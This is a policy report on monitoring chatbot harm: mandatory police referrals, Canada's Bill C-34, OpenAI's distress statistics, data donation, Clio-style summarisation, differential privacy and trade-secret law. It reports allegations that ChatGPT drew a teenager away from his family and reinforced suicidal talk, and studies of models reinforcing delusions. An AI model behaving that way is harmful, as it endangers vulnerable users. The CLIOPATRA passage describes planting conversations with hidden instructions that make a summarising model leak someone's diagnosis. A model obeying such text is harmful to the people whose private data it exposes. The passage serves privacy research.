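US law already requires online companies to report users for one kind of crime. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit, runs the CyberTipline under federal law, reviews the reports and passes them to police in the United States and abroad. The largest providers face fines of up to $1 million for repeated failures to report.

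The law sets few requirements for what a report must contain. Providers decide whether to include the user's name, internet address, location or the files, so some reports contain almost nothing the police can use. Providers must keep the reported material for a year.

Companies do not have to look for this material. If the government forced them to search, courts could treat them as agents of the state, and defendants could argue that the evidence came from a warrantless search. A federal appeals court has held that police needed a warrant to open files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. A law that made AI companies scan every conversation for violent plans would raise the same problem and could undermine the prosecutions it was meant to help.

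NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a change that let platforms bundle related reports about a single viral image. NCMEC put the number of separate incidents in 2024 at 29.2 million, so the drop in reports does not mean that abuse nearly halved. Like the FDA's summary reports, the figures depend on how companies group events into reports.

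Reports involving generative AI rose much faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Only five of the roughly 245 companies that filed reports in 2023 were generative AI companies, and most of the AI-related reports that year came from the social networks where people shared the images. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. That increase could reflect more abuse, more users, a new image-upload feature or better detection, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

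More reports have not always given the police more to act on. NCMEC received over a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected material in data it had collected to train its models. NCMEC said it could not act on those reports because they did not show where the material had come from.

Police struggle with the number of reports they receive. Stanford researchers who interviewed officers, platform staff and NCMEC employees found in 2024 that police could not easily tell which of many similar reports would lead to a child in danger. In 2023 NCMEC marked about 64,000 reports, roughly one in 570, as urgent.

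The CyberTipline's job is also easier than a violence hotline's would be. Possessing child sexual abuse images is itself a crime, and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints with very few mistakes. A conversation about shooting people is usually legal, and may come from a novelist, a frightened student or someone who will never act on it.

### Why most alarms would be false

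Even good software will mostly raise false alarms when the events it looks for are rare enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a chatbot has one billion users and that 100 of them are planning a serious attack. Software detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users.

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 999,999,900 / 10,000 ≈ 100,000

Only 90 of about 100,090 alerts concern a real planner, or one in 1,100, and another ten planners trigger no alert. If the company sent every alert to the police and each required four hours of an officer's time, the false ones would take 400,000 hours, the yearly work of more than 200 officers.

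Even if better software cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in a million, it would still produce 1,000 false alerts for 90 true ones. For half the alerts to be right, the rate would have to fall to about one in 11 million.

Human review helps more. If staff read all 100,090 flagged conversations, dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, the police would receive about 1,000 mistaken referrals and 81 correct ones, so one in 13 would concern a real planner. At ten minutes per conversation, the review would take about nine full-time employees, which a company with a billion users can afford. The base rate is therefore a strong argument against sending alerts to the police automatically, but a weaker one against referrals after careful review.

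The most generous assumption in this calculation is that reviewers would dismiss 99% of false alerts. Reviewers see only text, often from a stranger in another country, and in the hardest cases the text isn't enough to decide. They may also become less willing to dismiss alerts after a widely reported failure. If they dismissed only 90% of the false alerts, the police would get 10,000 mistaken referrals, and one in 124 of all referrals would be right.

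The alerts also couldn't be used to count planners. If there were 100,000 false alerts, their number would typically vary by around 300 by chance (the square root of 100,000), which is more than three times the number of true alerts. The number of planners could therefore double from one year to the next without visibly changing the total.

### Should companies have to report?

Eby called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and described OpenAI's promises as "cold comfort" to the people affected, according to The Logic. One argument for requiring companies to report threats is that sometimes only the company can see a plan, and the people in danger can't protect themselves from a threat they don't know about. Another is that each company now sets its own threshold, so whether the police hear of a threat may depend on which chatbot the person used. OpenAI's letter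 strengthens this second argument, because it shows that the company loosened its threshold after consulting outside experts.

A legal standard would also change who decides whether to report a user. If the plaintiffs are right that leaders overruled the staff who had read the messages, a statute would have given those staff a rule to cite. It could also protect companies that report in good faith, which matters because the emergency exception is narrow.

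Opponents expect a duty to report users to police to produce far too many reports. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece on the website of a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that companies will report too many users if they face a large fine for missing one attacker but no penalty for mistaken referrals. It adds that police could receive private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. Advocates quoted by The Logic (2026) warn that efforts to prevent violence could expose intimate exchanges.

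Fear of being reported to the police might also stop people in distress from confiding in chatbots. That would be bad if the chatbot would have steered them to help but good if it would have encouraged them to do harm, and nobody has good figures on which happens more often. The same fear could lead the few users who are actually planning violence to switch to models that run on their own computers, where no company sees the messages.

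Canadian academics disagree about whether a planned law on online harms should cover chatbots. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to ministers two weeks after the shooting, urged the government to include them, while noting the limits of relying on the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, replied that applying the law to chatbots would mean dismantling its privacy safeguards, which the government had added after an earlier version drew criticism for encouraging rapid reports to police (Geist, 2026).

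If companies are to have a duty to report users to police, the evidence favours a narrow one. It would apply only after an employee has read the messages and concluded that someone intends serious violence, and it would penalise ignoring that conclusion but not an honest misjudgement. Even this could backfire, since a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations. The rule would need to set a minimum level of review, and the CyberTipline shows why lawmakers hesitate to require one.

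### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government chose not to require companies to call the police when it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require large chatbot services to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The interruption would not identify the user to anyone. Van Rootselaar might have ignored it, but it would not have depended on a reviewer's estimate of how imminent the danger was.

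The bill would require each company to disclose information about police referrals by sending a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publishing a version of it. The bill covers content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, which is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "credible and imminent".

| Information about referrals | To the Commission | To the public |
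|---|---|---|
| The company's criteria and process, "if any" | Yes | Yes, unless it is a trade secret or confidential business information |
| Number of referrals | Yes | Yes, unless publication could prejudice an investigation |
| Police forces that received them | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Circumstances of each referral | Yes | No |

The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. However, the bill would let the government prescribe further measures for users who express an intention to kill or injure someone, and a later regulation might require referrals. The critics' worry about vague duties therefore has some basis. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher maximums for offences, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler.

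The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in mid-November. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which ones pass. Most of the debate has concerned the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hate speech. The clauses on police referrals have had much less attention.

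### Publishing thresholds and totals

Before the bill appeared, Geist (2026) proposed a middle course in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, which would require companies to disclose information but not to refer users to the police. Companies would publish their safety and escalation policies, which set out when a worrying conversation goes to a reviewer, a manager or the police. They would also publish yearly figures on government and police demands for user data. These demands come from the authorities, while referrals come from the companies, so readers need figures on both to know how often conversations reach the police.

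If OpenAI had published its criteria in early 2025, a threat assessment specialist could have objected that attackers do not always discuss a target, means and timing in one place. OpenAI reached that conclusion with help from outside experts, but only after it had closed Van Rootselaar's case.

Publishing the criteria could also help someone evade them. Someone planning harm who knows that naming a date triggers a referral will leave the date out. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing the general standard and keeping the software's settings private. O'Leary described the revised standard this way in her letter, and she promised more transparency about referrals.

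Bill C-34 would leave the referral totals hard to interpret. Fifty referrals could come from a careful company with few dangerous users or a careless one with many. To tell which, an outsider would also need to know how many users the company has and how many accounts its software flagged, its staff read and the company banned. The bill's list requires only the number of referrals, although regulations could add the others. Outsiders would also need the date of any change to the company's referral threshold, because loosening it raises the count even if users behave the same.

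If a company disclosed that it had made only one referral to a small town's police force, residents might guess whom it concerned. Publishing a national total or combining several years of figures would avoid this.

The company also cannot tell how many of its referrals concerned a real danger. Only the police know whether an officer found a weapon, an unhappy teenager or someone writing fiction, and C-34 does not require them to report back. With a yearly RCMP count of referrals received, sorted by what officers found, companies could adjust their thresholds, and legislators could see whether one referral in 13 or one in a thousand concerns a real danger.

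## Access to usage data and the protection of users

Only OpenAI can count how many ChatGPT users seem to be in a mental health crisis, because it holds their conversations. Tracking harm can rely on those counts, so unlike a police referral, it need not expose the people who wrote the messages.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of weekly users who showed each of three kinds of warning sign. The last column of this table converts these shares into numbers of people.

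| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 70,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 150,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 150,000 |

Some users show more than one sign, so the rows overlap. Across all ChatGPT users, the second row came to more than a million people a week, the figure in Dawn's headline *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*.

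OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially and might not be comparable with later ones. Its software cannot find enough real cases without raising some false alarms. Interpreting the 0.07% therefore requires knowing the software's recall (the share of real cases it finds) and its false alarm rate (the share of other users it wrongly flags).

flagged share = (real share × recall) + (share of other users × false alarm rate)

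If the software found half the real cases and raised no false alarms, the real share would be 0.14%. If it found 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users, the real share would be 0.025%. The first figure is nearly six times the second. OpenAI did not publish either error rate or say whether it had corrected for them.

The definition of mental health use can affect its measured rate even more than the software does. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis that applied one classifier to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations using two definitions. The share counted as mental health use was 0.21% when the definition required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough.

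A weekly share also doesn't show how many different people are affected over a year. If the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would still be 0.07%. If they were new people each week, it would approach 3.6% (52 × 0.07%). OpenAI could tell which case is closer to the truth by checking how often the same accounts appear.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated these shares. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the company released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists what outsiders still cannot check about the alerts to parents, including how many families have linked their accounts, how long an alert takes to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI could publish the first two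 figures without exposing any conversations. For the third, it would have to estimate how many cases its software misses.

### The messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations and sued OpenAI. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, the court filings show that he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. They also show that over the following months it became a confidant that remembered details of his life, discouraged him from talking to his family, and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did.

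The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that the excerpts lacked context and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and it filed fuller transcripts under seal. The public has therefore seen only the passages that the two sides selected from months of conversations.

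OpenAI's weekly shares don't show whether a user's flags are increasing. A user with two flagged messages in one week and 20 in a later week counts once in each, so the share would not change as the danger grew.

A company's chat logs are sometimes the only record that a person in crisis confided in a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A health department could count her death as a suicide, but nothing in her medical file would have shown that she had talked to the chatbot.

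Lawsuits may reveal more such records. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* notes that a court has coordinated several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one California proceeding. But lawsuits arise from the worst outcomes, so even complete transcripts from every case could not show how often long, intimate use ends badly.

### Checking the companies' figures

AI companies regularly publish statistics on use. OpenAI, for example, has divided conversations into asking, doing and expressing, and tested its classifications against public chat logs, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. The test checks the classification software but not the choice of what to publish. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that there is "no independent source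 to corroborate" the companies' reports.

Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to an outside check in August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health with their chatbots. Transluce released this information as a dataset, along with a template of the legal agreements. It also used the information to make its simulated users more realistic, then ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of AI models. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

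These results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved. They cannot confirm OpenAI's estimates of how many people are in distress, because Transluce decided how many of its simulated users would be in crisis and designed many of them as difficult cases.

### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can bypass the companies by asking users for their conversations. Many chatbots let people export their history, and researchers can ask the people who share theirs about age, health or loneliness, which a company's logs may not contain. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes a researcher who turned to real chat logs after concluding that simulations were not enough.

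Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent. It covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. This sample is large enough to compare common uses but too small to study rare harms. If OpenAI's rate of 0.07% a week applied, about three or four of the 5,000 users would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The conversations also average only 3.5 exchanges, whereas Jacob Irwin's reached hundreds of messages a day.

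*ShareChat* (2025) is larger, with 142,808 conversations taken from links that users had made public. People rarely publish a link to a conversation that embarrasses them, so the dataset probably contains few of the exchanges that matter most for tracking harm.

Donated conversations can also show how people's use of AI changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants increasingly treated the chatbot as a companion and disclosed more varied personal information. Conversations in which they followed a suggestion the model had initiated quadrupled over the period. A dataset of isolated conversations could show how common such behaviour was, but not whether the same people were changing.

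The main weakness of data donation is that it depends on who volunteers. NYU Center for Social Media & Politics' *Beyond Red Teaming* points out that donors may be unusual in ways researchers cannot measure and therefore cannot correct for. People in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to volunteer, and people who have died cannot. The centre recommends that companies make donation easy, because each extra step drives away some participants.

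The privacy problem is also larger than supporters of data donation suggest. Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies, argues in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (2025) that a chatbot conversation, unlike social media data, involves only the user. But people write to chatbots about their partners, children, patients and colleagues. ChatGPT's notes on Irwin mentioned his breakup, so donating them would have disclosed something about his former partner, who had not agreed to take part.

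### What the law can compel

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, lets outside researchers obtain data without relying on the company's goodwill. The research must concern large-scale risks in the EU, which can include serious harm to mental well-being. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

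The article applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Masiello noted in October 2025 that chatbot providers were not yet subject to it. By then, OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, which is above the threshold. But if the Commission designated that feature as a search engine, OpenAI could still argue that the duty covered only searches, and not personal conversations such as one about a user's marriage.

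As enacted, California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. Operators must give the number of times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must post the data online.

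Like a count of police referrals, this number will depend on how well each company detects danger. SB 243 does not require operators to report the number of users, the cases they missed or what happened after a referral. Reporting these would make the count far more useful without identifying anyone.

US federal and state investigators can demand much more. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure harm to children and teenagers. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. It could use the same power to ask OpenAI for the error rates missing from the company's estimates.

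The FTC can also issue subpoenas when it investigates a suspected violation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety that summer, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

These powers give access to internal records that no researcher could obtain, but they are poorly suited to tracking harm over time. An investigation covers only a few companies at a time, and the public may learn little until it ends. The FTC sent similar study orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. If a study of chatbots took that long, the products on the market when it began would be obsolete by the time it ended.

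### How Sentinel sends questions to the data

Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring medical products, avoids collecting patients' records in one place. The Center for Humane Technology cites it as a model for AI research because confidential data stay with the hospitals and insurers that hold them. It works as a distributed query, a question that the holders of the data answer themselves:

1. Each participating insurer or health system copies its records into a common format, with the same tables and codes for enrolment, prescriptions, diagnoses and procedures.
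2. The FDA frames a question, such as how often new users of two blood thinners have serious bleeding.
3. A coordinating centre turns the question into a computer program and sends the same program to every partner.
4. Each partner runs it on its own computers and checks the output.
5. The partners return totals, such as the number of patients, days of treatment and bleeds in each age group.
6. The centre combines the totals, and the FDA interprets them.

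Usage data can help regulators interpret adverse-event reports. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. A query through the pilot of its Sentinel system found 1.6 hospital cases of stomach or intestinal bleeding per 100,000 days of treatment among new users of dabigatran, compared with 3.5 among new users of the older drug warfarin. The large number of reports probably reflected the attention that a new drug attracts.

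But the query had not fully adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger study of Medicare patients, which the FDA announced in 2014, found that dabigatran caused more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines than warfarin, but fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain. A distributed query can give a quick answer, but investigators still have to check that the groups they compare are similar.

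### The same system for AI companies

An AI version would need a common format for usage records. For each account and week, a company could store the number of messages, the model version, the features in use, an age band, and flags for signs such as delusions or suicidal planning. An agency could then ask how many accounts showed signs of delusion for three weeks in a row. The answers below are invented and cover one quarter.

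| Company | Active accounts | Accounts that match | Matches per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | 9,000 | 45 |
| B | 60 million | 2,400 | 40 |
| C | 40 million | 600 | 15 |
| Total | 300 million | 12,000 | 40 |

Companies' reported rates may not be comparable because each company's detection software may differ. Medical records contain diagnosis codes that doctors entered, but a conversation has no code until software assigns one. The agency could send every company the same test conversations, for which clinicians had already agreed the right answers. Suppose that A, B and C report 45, 40 and 15 delusional users per million, and the test shows that A and B detect 90% of such users and C only 30%. Dividing each reported rate by the share detected gives 50 per million for A, 44 for B and 50 for C, so C looked safest only because its software missed more cases. A full correction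 would also subtract false alarms.

Counting the same person at several companies is a smaller problem, and a survey of users could help correct it. The system would not cover downloaded models.

The difference from Sentinel that is harder to overcome is that an insurer's records contain both a patient's prescription and any later bleed. AI companies have users' conversations but not their hospital admissions, so company totals could show that a warning sign had become more common, but not that more people had become ill. Linking conversations to admissions would require someone to match accounts to patients.

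Volunteers could permit that match. The UK Biobank, another of the Center for Humane Technology's models, follows the health of half a million people who agreed to take part. At OpenAI's rate, a group that size would include about 350 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, if volunteers resembled other users. Volunteers would probably differ from other users, but researchers could still compare those who became ill with those who did not.

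### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

Companies need a way to turn millions of conversations into statistics without employing people to read them. Anthropic published the first detailed method, Clio, in December 2024. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, an AI model does the reading:

1. **Extract features.** The model answers set questions about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. A long exchange in which a nurse asks whether television presenters are sending her messages might become "user seeks help interpreting perceived hidden messages".
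2. **Cluster.** Software converts each short description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
3. **Drop small clusters.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A second model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
4. **Check for leaks.** Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

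In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, the final summaries contained no private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not a serious obstacle to regular use.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam. A cluster of near-identical requests revealed the network, which would not have been visible in any single conversation.

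Clio is better at finding an unexpected harm than at measuring it. The 94% figure applies to topics, and the team did not test how well Clio judges a user's emotional state or a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the summaries tend to "assume the worst" and advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. A model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. The appendix recommends fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", when the aim is to count.

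### A trial with outside researchers

By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it for a small distributed query. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR wrote their own questions. Anthropic ran these questions on about 250,000 conversations for each group and returned only categories and totals.

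The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Nobody could check the finding against the conversations, because the researchers were not allowed to read them and Anthropic's staff do not read them for this kind of research.

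The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset whose conversations they could read, to reduce errors. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where casual and creative use is less common. Anthropic withheld one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

The contracts let the groups publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that would help people break its rules. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why. Still, Anthropic chose partners it already knew, ran the questions itself and made the final decision on what to share. In a regulator's system, someone other than the company would need to make those choices.

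The pilot also excluded business customers and companies that build products on Claude. A companion app that used Claude under its own brand would therefore not appear in the results, even if its users were harmed more than people who use Claude directly.

### How summaries can leak

Removing small groups does not always hide them. The appendix gives an example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The company suppressed the high-frustration category for being too small, but a reader can subtract and find that it contained one conversation. That reveals little unless the reader already knows who was in the cluster.

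An attacker can also plant conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. For example, if the system discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker who knows a person's age, sex and one symptom can submit 49 conversations with those details, worded to draw that person's conversation into the same cluster. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the model to include the person's disease in its summary. If the cluster survives, it must contain at least one other conversation, and the published summary may name the disease.

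Researchers tested attacks that tried to identify the diseases of 100 invented patients hidden among 1,000 conversations. With Claude models running the system, the best attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details. When the attack guessed only if a matching summary appeared, it named a disease in 17% of cases and was right every time. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it still succeeded for 2% of targets.

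Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations, and most of those planted would never enter the sample. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not test for this.

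Anthropic has the stronger case when the study is occasional. If a company sampled one conversation in 400, an attacker would need to plant about 20,000 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. But harm surveillance is continuous, and an agency looking for rare events would want every conversation analysed, which would remove most of the protection that sampling provides.

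### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on guessing what an attacker might do. A program adds random noise to its results, so that they look almost the same whether or not any one record is in the data. Its formal definition, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use for chatbot conversations, compares two datasets that differ by one record:

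Pr[result with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

Pr means probability, and the inequality must hold for every possible set of results, in both directions. ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the odds of any result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) allows a tiny chance that the limit fails, and it can be zero. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that a particular person was in the data, the published result could raise that to at most about 1.6%.

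For a simple count in which each person adds at most one, the usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is:

√2 / ε = 1.414 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8

The noise is the same size whatever the count, so its effect depends on how many people the count covers.

| True count | Typical error as a share of the count | Range of 95% of published results |
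|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.2% | 1,194 to 1,206 |
| 3 | 94% | −3 to 9 |

The noise added to protect users' privacy has little effect on a count of 1,200 users with signs of distress, but it makes a count of three deaths unreliable. There is an 11% chance that the published number of deaths would be zero or less, and the same chance that it would be six or more, so a health agency could not tell whether deaths had doubled or stopped.

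An agency can reduce the problem by publishing counts of rare events less often. If three cases occur each week, a single annual count would be 156, with the same typical error of 2.8. The agency would then know the rate fairly precisely but could not respond to a sudden rise until the end of the year. For deaths and other severe events, confidential individual reports to a regulator are a better source than noisy public totals.

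Urania applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it forms clusters, estimates their sizes and counts their most common keywords. Each conversation can contribute only a few words from a fixed list, and the model that writes the summaries receives only the chosen keywords. An instruction planted in a chat therefore cannot make that model repeat someone's diagnosis. The system's total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three steps.

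Google has used Urania to analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). The analysis described hundreds of popular uses, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. Other methods are appearing, and *SHIP* (2026) reports experiments on five with strict guarantees.

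Google's differential privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results can reveal, ε, can rise to 2, which allows that person's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 7.4. The heaviest users, who may be the most vulnerable, therefore get the weakest protection. Applying the guarantee to each account solves this, provided that nobody has several accounts.

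### Following one person over months

Connecting one person's conversations over time is the most revealing kind of analysis, but also the most dangerous for users. It is the only way to see that Adam Raine's flagged messages were increasing, or that he had gone from using the chatbot for homework help to confiding in it. For this reason, the Center for Humane Technology wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymous user across sessions. Anthropic's Clio summarises each conversation separately, and the company has said it would reconsider its privacy assumptions if it supported research that followed users.

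Replacing a user's name with a number does little to protect someone with a long record. Suppose an anonymous user's conversations reveal that she lives in a city of one million. Her sex narrows the candidates to 500,000, her year of birth to about 6,000, and a job held by one adult in 200 to about 30. If she also mentions separating from a partner in a particular month, and one person in 100 there did so that month, she is probably the only candidate left. A former partner or colleague who recognized her could then read everything else she had written.

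Adding noise does not allow unlimited follow-up either, because each new statistic about the same people weakens their privacy protection. If an agency published 26 weekly counts and kept the total ε at 0.5, each count could use only about 0.019, and its typical error would rise from 2.8 to about 74.

A better approach is for the company to track accounts internally and release one number. Its software could track flags on each account for six months and report how many accounts had gone from fewer than three flags a week to more than 20. Each person would change the total by at most one, however many messages they had sent, so the typical error would still be 2.8 at ε = 0.5. The agency would learn how common the pattern in the Raine complaint was without receiving anyone's history.

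Querying companies' usage data works only for a pattern that someone has already described. Researchers would first have to find the pattern in full transcripts, which could come from volunteers who agreed to long-term follow-up or from families who chose to share a relative's messages. They could study these transcripts on a secure system that prevents copying. A query to the companies would then show whether the pattern was common among people who had never volunteered.

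The company would also have to keep some data for the whole period, which creates a risk even if the results are private, because hackers could steal the data and courts or police could demand it. The company can limit the damage by storing a weekly number for each account and deleting the text on its normal schedule, but a list of accounts with rising suicide flags would still be among the most sensitive files it held.

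## Trade secrets and what agencies may publish

Unlike privacy rules, which protect the people who appear in a company's records, trade-secret rules protect the company. They rarely stop an agency from obtaining a report, but they restrict what it can release afterwards.

### Which parts of a report could be secret

In most US states, information is a trade secret if it has value because competitors do not know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. EU law uses a similar test. Even a customer list can qualify.

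Federal courts apply a narrower definition of a trade secret when someone asks an agency for its records. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the federal public-records law, the information must be a plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product, and must result from innovation or substantial effort. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the features and performance of a finished air bag did not qualify because they did not concern how the company made it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's replies count as performance and its training method counts as production.

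Information that fails this test can still stay secret if it is confidential "commercial or financial" information. The table applies both categories to an AI incident report. No court appears to have ruled on such a report, so the table's answers are inferred from cases about other products.

| Part of the report | Trade secret under the federal definition? | Confidential commercial information? |
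|---|---|---|
| How the company designed and trained the model | Probably | Yes |
| Settings of filters and monitors | Possibly | Probably |
| Names of business customers | No | Probably, if the company keeps them private |
| Usage totals | No | Probably, unless the company publishes them |
| What the model did | Unlikely | Disputable |
| Date and type of harm | No | Unlikely |
| Name of a model on public sale | No | No |

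Records of what the model did are the hardest to classify, because courts disagree about what counts as "commercial" information. One court ordered closer review of records of medical emergencies on airline flights, reasoning that the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur in the air and so were not commercial. Another refused to assume that details of Volkswagen's compliance programme were commercial. But an appeals court accepted that safety reports from an institute of nuclear plant operators were commercial, because their release could affect the operators' business. An AI company would compare its incident files to the nuclear reports, while a journalist would compare them to the airline records. Courts have held that damage to reputation does not make information commercial, so the company could not rely on embarrassment alone.

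### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, courts generally treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain.

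The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* recounts the food-stamp dispute that changed the test. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. A trial judge found the predicted harm to competition speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, took over the case.

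In 2019 the Supreme Court sided with the grocers in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not require proof of competitive harm, but Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three of the nine justices, would have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*.

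The decision makes exposure data easier to withhold. An AI company that gave an agency its monthly number of conversations would need to show that it keeps the figure private, and perhaps that the agency had promised to do the same. It would no longer need to explain how a rival could use the figure.

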